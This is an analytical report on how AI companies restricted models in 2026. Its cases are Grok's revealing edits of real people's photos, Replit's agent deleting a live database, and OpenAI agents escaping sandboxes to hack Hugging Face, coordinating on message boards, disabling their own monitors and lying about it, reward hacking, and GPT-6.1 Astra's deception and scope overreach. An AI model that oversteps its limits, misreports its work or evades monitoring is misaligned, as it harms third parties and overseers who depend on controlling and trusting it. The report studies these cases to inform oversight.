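Many requests for revealing images of real people did not require getting around Grok's safeguards. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok typically refused to generate nudity but agreed to show people from photographs in revealing clothes. X's announcement supports this, because the company would not have needed a new block on bikini edits if Grok had already been refusing them. X and xAI told the Commissioner that "adversarial users" had deliberately got around the safeguards. Some users surely did, but that can't account for most of the images.

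Grok was therefore mostly following its instructions. It did what users asked, within limits that xAI had chosen, and the fault lay in which requests xAI had built it to accept. By contrast, Microsoft had not wanted Bing to become hostile, and Google had not wanted Gemini to depict the Founding Fathers inaccurately.

Training Grok to follow xAI's existing rules more closely would therefore only have made it more reliable at fulfilling these requests. xAI first had to decide that Grok should refuse them. It could then have enforced that decision with a filter, retraining, or both.

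The reasons xAI set such loose limits are disputed. Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that the company removed its guardrails, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites internal documents, reported in the press, that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. By one estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. Such a small team is good evidence of neglect, but it doesn't establish a motive. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded only that the companies had launched the tool without proper safeguards or enough thought about how it could harm privacy.

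These edits are hard to police because whether they are abusive depends on consent, which a photo doesn't show. A woman may want to see herself in a swimsuit before she buys it, and a clothing company may have a model's permission to alter her picture, but the same edit of a stranger's photo is abuse. A developer can ask for proof of consent, which xAI had no process for doing, or block all such edits. Blocking them prevents some harmless edits, but that seems a small loss compared with the harm to people whose pictures strangers have sexualized. Researchers have methods for removing concepts such as nudity from an image model, but removing nudity alone would not have stopped edits that put people in ordinary swimwear.

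Better training could have helped in Reuters' test, where the reporters told Grok outright that the subjects did not consent. A developer can train a model to refuse after such a warning. Few abusers would volunteer it, however, so for the usual request, made without any mention of consent, the protection has to come from a general rule.

xAI could also have turned off all editing of real people in every version of Grok until it had a working rule, as Google did with Gemini's images of people. Subscribers would have lost many harmless edits for a while. By narrowing the feature in steps, xAI kept those edits available, but left other people exposed each time it missed a route.

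### What governments and regulators did

Three countries blocked Grok entirely. Indonesia did so on January 10 and Malaysia on January 11, both before X announced its content limits, and the Philippines followed on January 16. All three restored access by February 1, after X or xAI had added safeguards or promised to. The blocks were the broadest restrictions in the episode, and they also prevented people from using Grok for harmless purposes. Many other governments were also pressing X, so it is hard to say how much the blocks influenced the company.

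The formal investigations have been much slower.

| Authority | First steps in 2026 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, United Kingdom | Opened an investigation on January 12 | Still open, with no provisional decision |
| European Commission | Ordered X to preserve documents on January 8; announced an investigation on January 26 | Undecided |
| California Attorney General | Opened an investigation on January 14; demanded on January 16 that xAI stop | No outcome apparent |
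| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Opened an investigation on January 15 | Found on June 11 that both companies had broken the law; monitoring their promised changes |

MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026) reported that Ofcom's investigation excludes xAI, because Britain's Online Safety Act limits what the regulator can do about images that people create with a standalone chatbot. Ofcom can still examine whether X assessed and reduced the risk of deepfakes spreading on its network. Britain's data protection regulator opened separate investigations into X and xAI on February 3.

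On October 14, Ofcom narrowed its case to focus on X's duties to protect people from illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that some accounts without a verified age had been able to see pornography on X. X fixed this after Ofcom raised it, although the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

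The European Union's case also depends on how closely Grok and X are connected. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess the risks that their services create. Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk in one of them. She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. If the Commission disagrees, a platform could add a risky AI tool and leave it out of its risk assessment.

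An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect at the start of December 2026, and Simões (2026), in *Criar nudez falsa com IA já é ilegal na Europa*, linked it to the Grok case. Vergnolle doubts that adding rules is better than enforcing the ones Europe already had. Her doubt is reasonable because the Commission's investigation is still undecided after ten months. But a ban on the tools themselves may cover standalone apps more easily than a law about social networks can.

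California Attorney General Rob Bonta sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter covering intimate deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). A month later he was setting up an AI accountability program while the investigation continued, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). St. Clair, three teenagers from Tennessee, the city of Baltimore and a British member of Parliament have sued over the images.

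Canada's regulator has gone furthest in addressing who is responsible for what Grok makes, which is the question behind the subscriber limit. X and xAI argued that users bear "primary responsibility" because they choose the photo and write the request. On that view, making users easier to identify would be a sensible main response. The Commissioner disagreed. He found that because the companies had developed and hosted the tool and offered it commercially, they had to make sure the people in the pictures had consented. The companies rejected his conclusions but promised further privacy measures. He welcomed those promises but recorded the complaint as unresolved because neither company had shown that its new safeguards worked.

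## Agents: Replit's deleted database and OpenAI's paused models

Unlike a chatbot or image generator, an agent produces commands that other software carries out, so it can do damage directly. Its developer can therefore also restrict what it can reach. Replit did this in July 2025, after its coding agent deleted a customer's live database. A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI twice paused parts of its research while it tightened the agents' access, and it also changed how it trained them.

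### A database deleted during a freeze

Replit sells a service in which a customer describes an app in ordinary language and an agent writes and runs the code. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for business software professionals, was building an app with it and posting his progress on X. The app's database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but on about the ninth day it ran a command that wiped the database.

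When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent said it had ignored the freeze and "panicked" on seeing empty results. That reply is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model produces an explanation of its past actions in the same way as any other text. The agent also told him that he couldn't get the data back, but he recovered it by restoring an earlier version of the project. He had previously caught the agent inventing data during the project, despite repeated instructions not to.

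Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. Replit had begun giving each app separate development and live databases, so that an agent could test changes without touching real users' data. He pointed out that customers could restore a whole project from a backup with one click. Replit was also working on a planning-only mode, in which the agent could discuss changes with a customer but not make them.

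Replit announced no retraining and was poorly placed to do any, because it had built its agent largely on Anthropic's Claude models, whose weights it did not control. It said it would make the agent search Replit's documentation, which changes the model's input. But its main fix was to cut off the agent's access to live data. That was probably the right choice for this incident, because Lemkin's clear instructions had already failed to stop the agent.

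### Why a missing permission is stronger than an instruction

Software companies were separating development databases from live ones long before AI agents existed, because human programmers also delete things by accident. The practice follows from least privilege, the principle that a program or person should have only the access their task needs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in a 1975 paper on computer security. For example, a program that writes a weekly sales report needs to read the sales table but not change it. If it has read-only access, it can't alter or delete the sales data even if it has a bug or an attacker exploits it.

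An instruction to an agent is text in the model's input, along with the code, the error messages and everything else from the session. Whether the agent follows it depends on how the model weighs all that text when it chooses its next command. A permission, by contrast, is a rule in the database software, which checks each command and rejects the ones the account may not run. The software blocks a forbidden command even if the agent has misread the instruction, lost track of it or found a reason to set it aside.

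The difference between training an agent better and restricting its access grows with use. Suppose an agent follows a "do not delete" instruction 99.9% of the time, and the instruction matters 10,000 times a day across all its customers. The agent would break the instruction about ten times a day. Better training might reduce that to one. If the agent's account can't delete live data, all of those attempts fail with an error message.

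Least privilege also has drawbacks. An agent that can't change live data can't repair it either, so a person has to approve or make the change. The new code must also reach the live app eventually, and a harmful change can get through if the customer approves it without reading it. A planning-only mode restricts the agent only if the software withholds its editing tools, rather than just giving it another instruction.

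Permissions can also fail when the software that enforces them has flaws. Replit's agent used access it already had, but OpenAI's agents in 2026 were much better at finding flaws in the software meant to contain them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets shared by other organizations. Between July 9 and 13, 2026, OpenAI's agents took more than 17,600 hacking actions against Hugging Face's systems, according to Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. The whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those inside Hugging Face, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. They ran code on dozens of its servers, gained complete control of one, and obtained some private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the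 road ahead* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that they also reached four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, to learn what its models could do and what safeguards they would need. The agents were supposed to work separately in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a program can affect. Instead, they set up shared message boards, got onto the internet and looked for answers to the test. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its public models, also took part.

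The test itself probably made matters worse, because an agent that can't solve a task and doesn't stop has a lot of time to try other things. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident were among those 198.

OpenAI had warning signs well before the attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service. The security team closed the routes it knew about and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI resumed the tests. By July 8 the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. The people leading the repair had not understood what the agents were doing, so they fixed the service without asking whether the models would try again.

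Hugging Face cut off the agents on July 13 and disclosed the attack three days later. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm only on July 19, and the company linked the alarm to the attack the next day. It said publicly on July 21 that its models were responsible.

### The other incidents OpenAI disclosed

The attack turned out to be the most serious of many incidents. In September, outsiders revealed that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board. According to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI then adopted a voluntary framework for disclosing such incidents and published six. In one, a version of its Astra model left notes for its later self during training, with instructions to feel no obligation to be subservient. OpenAI counted 27 such notes. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol left notes about concealing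 its mistakes.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases by October 16. One agent had downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. Another had paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet the testers had not given it. In a third case, a model OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports on an evaluation.

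Most of the 19 cases dated from May or June, and OpenAI took months to find or publish them. The scarcity of later cases is weak evidence that its changes worked, because OpenAI may not have found more recent incidents yet. By late October it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, so the 19 cases can't include every incident.

OpenAI also disclosed that agents searching federal websites over the summer had gone beyond their tasks. One agent, for instance, found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the agencies found no sign that the agents had obtained nonpublic information or damaged agency systems. These incidents did little harm, but they show that agents can exceed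 their tasks even when looking up information, not only when asked to hack, as in ExploitGym.

### What each pause covered

OpenAI had already restricted one model before it knew about the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a model that the company had trained for long tasks and given to a limited number of staff. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access, then used the failures to build new tests and improve its alignment work.

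OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first of the two larger pauses, which began after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI first stopped running its leading models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It soon provided a safer way to execute code and then decided case by case which workloads could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer.

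OpenAI had another reason besides the attack. On August 7 it determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. The company therefore had to prepare for a stronger model while still repairing the environment that a weaker one had escaped.

OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests during the pause. A company newsletter, *Pacing our model development*, said that OpenAI was not pausing all research, all training or its products for customers.

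OpenAI announced the second pause on September 25, a few hours after disclosing the federal website incidents. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the pause to a separate event on September 20, when an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment. It also says that a kill switch failed. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story, says that the model briefly gained limited internet access. It dates the event to September 2, which may be a misprint for September 20.

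| | First pause | Second pause |
|---|---|---|
| Began | After the July attack | Between the September 20 escape and the September 25 announcement |
| Training | Two weeks without reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; largest planned run held longer | Training of the most capable models |
| Evaluation | ExploitGym runs stopped; smaller evaluations continued | Evaluation of the most capable models |
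| Tool use | No code execution or internet-connected tools for leading models in research clusters, until OpenAI cleared each workload | Covered by the halt; internal use of leading models also stopped |
| Condition for resuming | Stronger isolation and monitoring; for the largest run, more evidence of alignment as well | Confidence that additional safeguards were in place |
| Resumed | Two-week pause over by August 18, but many Astra workloads and the largest run still on hold | October 1 |

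The second pause was broader but lasted only between 6 and 11 days. OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

Anthropic also paused some training, although it had seemed to take the opposite position. In mid-August it said that its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in a 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). The pause followed two incidents, one involving unauthorized actions by its model Claude Mythos 5.

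### What OpenAI changed in access and in training

On July 21, OpenAI said in *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* that it was imposing strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity". Over the following weeks it strengthened the isolation of any work that runs code written by a model, and separated riskier work from the internet and from its other internal networks. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and applied the principle of least privilege by cutting back standing privileges, meaning access that an account keeps even when it doesn't need it. By October OpenAI had barred models from the live internet during training and evaluation.

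The changes to training address a fault in how OpenAI had rewarded its models. If an agent finds the answer to a task by cheating, and the grader checks only the answer, reinforcement learning makes similar cheating more likely, a problem researchers call reward hacking. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the internal research model, it found that agents had increasingly searched their surroundings for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that some agents had received positive rewards for doing so. Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, gave the same explanation of the attack in a September essay.

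OpenAI says it now uses more graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward a model for recognizing that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The company is also building training exercises that teach agents to distrust instructions from unauthorized sources and to stay within their original task when they find new tools or exposed passwords. The exercises on unauthorized instructions are a response to the message board incident, in which one agent dropped its objection to an unauthorized action after another agent told it to go ahead.

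A third kind of change was monitoring, which neither removes an ability nor retrains the model. OpenAI's new system checks the model's internal activity, its actions and its chain of thought (the working notes it writes before acting) for signs of trouble. Monitoring restricts the model when someone acts on an alert. If an alert is in the most serious category, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

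OpenAI has published few results for any of this.

| Change | Type | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation, fewer privileges, no live internet | Restriction | No figure |
| Monitoring with a duty to pause | Detection, then restriction | Would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach |
| ChatGPT's usual system instructions and surrounding software | Mostly instructions | Attempts to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold |
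| New graders and training exercises | Retraining | No figure |

The 100-fold figure comes from a test that OpenAI built after the attack to measure how often a model compromises the infrastructure around it while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI had left out ChatGPT's usual instructions and control software in July, and the behavior became far rarer with them in place. "Can fall" presumably describes the best result, and OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the software. Still, the figure weakens the case against instructions, which can evidently prevent most bad behavior, though not all of it. If a model went wrong in one run out of ten, a 100-fold reduction would still leave one in 1,000, and a large laboratory runs its models far more than 1,000 times.

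The monitoring result probably overstates how well the new system works, because OpenAI tested it on the incident it already knew about, after using hindsight to make its monitors better at recognizing that kind of behavior. A different kind of attack might be harder to spot. Monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models.

Some evidence counts against isolation. The September escape happened after OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its research environments. In October METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations that had also investigated the July attack, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI had begun a campaign to find such weaknesses before an agent did, but the findings suggest that the barriers around its strongest models were still incomplete three months after the attack.

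OpenAI has not published scores from before and after the retraining comparable to those it gave for ChatGPT's answers to people in distress. The company says many of the advances are going into its next models. It could run the same infrastructure test on a model before and after the new training, with everything else unchanged, and publish both results.

### Ordinary engineering or a failure of training

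These restrictions can be read as ordinary engineering. Banks limit what their most trusted employees can do alone, and software companies keep careful programmers away from live data. By that standard, Replit should have had separate databases anyway, so adding them reveals little about the quality of its agent. Similarly, *Misalignment monitoring*, part of OpenAI's documentation for customers, warns that monitoring can miss problems and tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. A company would need that rule even for a very reliable agent, because some mistakes are too serious to allow even once.

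The circumstances of the July attack support this reading to some extent. OpenAI had asked its models to hack, given them tasks that may have had no solution, and deliberately left out safeguards that its customers' versions have. A laboratory that tests a hacking tool this way needs very strong containment, however well it has trained the tool.

The other reading is that OpenAI had to restrict its agents because training had not kept them within their tasks. OpenAI's account largely supports this, since it calls the behavior misaligned and lists training among the causes. The agents' working notes are also better evidence than the explanation Lemkin got from Replit's agent, because the models wrote them before acting. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Others read the message board and declined to take part. Training had evidently given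 the models some sense of the limits, but they didn't respect them consistently.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave misalignment as a reason for the August slowdown. Heath (2026) broke the news for TIME in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In Heath's summary, quoted by the newsletter thezvi, Altman told him that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". In late September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short in alignment tests.

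Both readings are partly right, because OpenAI imposed different restrictions for different reasons. Better isolation and fewer privileges are ordinary engineering, and OpenAI would need them even if its models had behaved well in July. The hold on its largest training run is harder to explain that way. If access had been the only problem, OpenAI could have started the run once the new sandboxes were ready, but it also wanted more evidence of alignment first. It would not have set that condition unless it doubted that its training methods were good enough for the next model.

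The two problems combined in the monitoring failures of early October. On October 3 an agent working on a repair turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. On October 6 OpenAI discovered that another agent had removed a monitor from a program it was moving and then falsely told the user that it hadn't. Both agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Least privilege would have prevented both changes, since neither task should have required the power to switch off monitoring. It would not have stopped the second agent from lying about its work, which training would have to address.

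OpenAI is now making its monitors harder to disable and testing whether models tend to evade them. By mid-October, GPT-6 Astra had become its flagship model. In its report on the end of the second pause, Reuters describes tighter security and the internet ban, but no new alignment results. It doesn't say whether OpenAI ever started the large run it had put on hold in the summer.

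## Two models held back: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's pauses in the summer and fall of 2026 mostly affected its own researchers, but two other decisions that year kept new models from the public. In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In September OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had misreported its own work and gone beyond its assigned tasks in tests. Anthropic was mainly worried about misuse, while OpenAI was worried about how its model would behave for any user.

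### What Anthropic found

Some of the most dangerous software flaws are zero-day vulnerabilities, which the software's makers don't yet know about and so have had no time to fix. An attacker normally needs expert skills both to find such a flaw and to write an exploit, a program that uses it to break in.

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws across major operating systems and browsers, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Mythos Preview With Partner-Only Access Under Project Glasswing*. One flaw in the operating system OpenBSD was 27 years old, and another in the video-processing program FFmpeg was 16. *Project Glasswing*, a set of notes on the model's system card, adds that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities without human help. It also did so well on capture-the-flag tests, in which hackers break into practice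 systems, that the tests could no longer measure its ability.

Mythos Preview was better at many other things too. It solved 93.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months old. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad it scored 97.6%, compared with 42.3% for Opus 4.6, according to WaveSpeedAI, an AI vendor that summarized the system card. The hacking ability was probably hard to separate from the abilities customers would pay for, since finding a subtle bug takes much the same skill whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it.

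### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview with Project Glasswing, a program meant to help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft. Anthropic promised usage credits worth as much as $100 million and pledged another $4 million to groups that work on open-source security. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) called the decision to withhold the model from the public unusual.

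WaveSpeedAI found that organizations could use Mythos Preview only by invitation and only for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon's cloud service offered it to approved customers, with priority for open-source maintainers and companies critical to the internet, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). In O'Brien and colleagues' taxonomy, Anthropic combined a user-based restriction with a use case restriction.

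Anthropic did not plan to release Claude Mythos Preview to everyone, but said it wanted users to eventually be able to deploy models of the same class safely. It published a 244-page report on the model's abilities and tests. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published such a report for a model it wasn't selling.

Anthropic's product page for the current version, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, lists changes in access without dates. Anthropic first extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in more than fifteen countries. It then gave a small group of partners an updated model, Mythos 5, but had to withdraw it temporarily, apparently because of export controls. It restored access for some US organizations after the US government approved. As of September 2026, only US organizations could use the next version, Mythos 5.1, according to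 mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. Foreign companies' access therefore depended on US policy as well as on Anthropic's judgment of them.

Security teams and life scientists can now apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through verification programs. By default, Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days to check for misuse, but some customers with stricter privacy terms are exempt.

A head start helps defenders only if they use it to fix flaws, and the number of flaws Anthropic reported doesn't show how many have been fixed. The head start was also short, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public in September, five months after the Mythos announcement. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests how well models exploit flaws, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*.

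### The same model with safeguards added

Anthropic has since released models of similar ability to the public under the name Claude Fable. Anthropic says these models have safeguards that "block or limit" performance in risky areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model.

The safeguards are therefore probably filters around the model, which would make them a capability restriction. Anthropic's product page doesn't describe how they work, and they could include some extra training. They seem to reduce performance only slightly in ordinary scientific work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. For hacking, where the safeguards matter most, Anthropic gives scores only for Mythos 5.2, so readers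 can't tell how much they limit Fable.

The same page has scores for Claude Opus 5.5, which is not one of the restricted Mythos models. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 did better than Mythos 5.1 on two cybersecurity tests and one protein design test.

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| CVE Rediscovery (cybersecurity) | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
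| Protein binder design | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |

Security teams also have to apply for access to Opus 5.5's advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic began by restricting one model, but it now mainly restricts who can use its stronger models without safeguards, so "Mythos 5.2" is in effect the name of an access level.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and planned to follow it in October with GPT-6.1 Astra, which could do more work without human help. On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*), and the company confirmed it that day.

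Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It would go ahead with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

Jain also said the model had improved on "laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and honest reporting (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). The Associated Press reported that the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorized behavior (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

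Persistence can plausibly cause both the improvement and the overstepping. Suppose a user asks an agent to update a sales report, and the agent can't open one of the files. A persistent agent tries other ways to get the numbers instead of handing over an incomplete report. This is useful if it finds a second copy in the same folder, but harmful if it uses a colleague's password. Training that rewards finished reports encourages both behaviors unless it also penalizes using the password.

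False reporting makes overstepping worse because users can't correct an action they don't know about. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, called the combination potentially dangerous.

The decision shows some progress in how OpenAI tests its models. After releasing a GPT-4o update that flattered users, the company promised to block launches over bad behavior, and it did so here.

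It also shows that improvements from training may not last from one version to the next. In the *Safety overview* (2026) published with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it was flagged about half as often for serious misaligned behavior. OpenAI credited changes throughout development, from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI canceled the next version over the same kind of behavior.

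OpenAI doesn't appear to have published scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders can't tell how far it fell short. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company saw high levels of deception, although "didn't quite" suggests a narrow miss. Anthropic had documented Mythos Preview in far more detail while withholding it. Jackson praised OpenAI's decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it.

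The Associated Press called the decision a delay, but OpenAI said it would work on the safety of future models instead, and its next Astra release was GPT-6.2. The cancellation did not cover every model in the 6.1 series. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in late October, reports safety tests of another one, GPT-6.1 Terra, including a test on avoiding deceptive interactions with users.

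### What changed in GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after canceling its predecessor. Paying ChatGPT users and outside developers got access immediately, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the same rating it gave GPT-6 Astra. It was also OpenAI's first public model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement, according to *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (EconoTimes, 2026).

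Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, goes through OpenAI's main safety findings, which compare the new model with GPT-6 Astra. Jain used the same baseline for the canceled model, so the new and canceled models can be compared.

| Behavior | GPT-6.1 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Staying within the task | Worse | Similar on most alignment tests, especially those of agents |
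| Honest reporting | Worse | More likely to omit known obstacles |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) | Not reported | Worse at first; OpenAI then adjusted what the model refuses |
| Signs of recognizing a test | Not reported | More |

The new model therefore seems to have reversed most of GPT-6.1 Astra's decline in staying within its task. Its record on honesty is less reassuring. An agent that couldn't run a program's tests, for instance, might report the program finished without mentioning the tests. A similar fault contributed to the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called "Blocker Deception", which presumably measures this behavior. OpenAI must have considered the fault smaller or less serious this time, but nobody outside the company can check without scores for the canceled model.

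It is also unclear how OpenAI changed the model's behavior. Mowshowitz's list of findings mentions the adjusted refusals and stronger safeguards, but no retraining aimed at the faults Jain described. OpenAI may have done such training without listing it.

The good test results are weaker evidence because the model showed signs of recognizing tests. A model that can tell a test from real work may stay within its task only when it is being tested. Mowshowitz argues that tests are becoming more misleading, so similar scores from a newer model mean OpenAI is losing ground. That goes further than the evidence, since recognizing a test doesn't prove that a model behaves worse elsewhere. But OpenAI relied heavily on such tests when it decided to release the model, so it would be useful to compare the test results with how often the model goes beyond its task in customers' real work.

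In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. OpenAI had said that similar findings for GPT-6 Astra came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. Such tests show what the model can do when asked, and are weaker evidence about what it does unprompted.

### Misuse and misbehavior

Good behavior alone would not have made Mythos Preview safe to release to everyone. A model that does exactly what its user asks and reports its actions honestly is more useful to a criminal than one that strays from the task and lies about it. Grok caused harm in a similar way, since it mostly did what its users told it to.

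Limiting GPT-6.1 Astra to carefully chosen users would not have fixed it either. A bank with excellent security staff would have received the same false reports, and might have relied on them for more important work. Anthropic gave only vetted partners access to Mythos 5, but one of the incidents that led the company to pause training involved unauthorized actions by that model.

Developers therefore need different evidence for each problem before they lift a restriction. Anthropic had to show that its safeguards would stop people from using Mythos-level abilities for attacks. OpenAI had to show that its next model would report its work accurately and stay within its task, whoever was using it.

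A powerful model can have both problems, and the more capable it is, the more harm its misbehavior can do. An agent with no hacking skill that ignores its limits may delete a file, but one that can find zero-day vulnerabilities may break into another company, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it strengthened its protections against harmful hacking "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment".

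### Whether better training could replace limited access

If Mythos Preview had reliably refused harmful hacking requests, Anthropic would have had less reason to limit who could use it. The limited access in April was therefore partly a result of how well Anthropic's training and filters worked at the time. The public release of the Fable models supports this, because they had the same abilities with different safeguards.

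OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is better evidence about training. Before the launch, OpenAI said it had trained the model to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests more reliably and added monitoring and other protections. It then released the model broadly and limited only its most advanced cybersecurity abilities, first to a group of testers and later to defenders in a program called Daybreak Blue. Better refusals evidently allowed OpenAI to restrict a few abilities instead of the whole model.

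But refusals sometimes fail, and an attacker can keep trying. If a model refuses 99% of attempts to get a working exploit, and each attempt is independent, someone who rewords the request 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer can prevent this by suspending accounts after repeated attempts, but that is a restriction on access. GPT-6.2's early trouble with jailbreaks also shows that resistance can decline from one version to the next.

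Attackers and defenders can send identical requests, which is a harder problem. The maintainer of an open-source program might ask a model to find the most serious flaw in the code and write an exploit for it. The exploit proves that the flaw is real and lets the maintainer check that a repair works. An attacker can copy the same public code and type the same words. Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't train a model to help one and refuse the other if it saw only the request. Similarly, the photos people gave Grok didn't show whether the people in them had consented.

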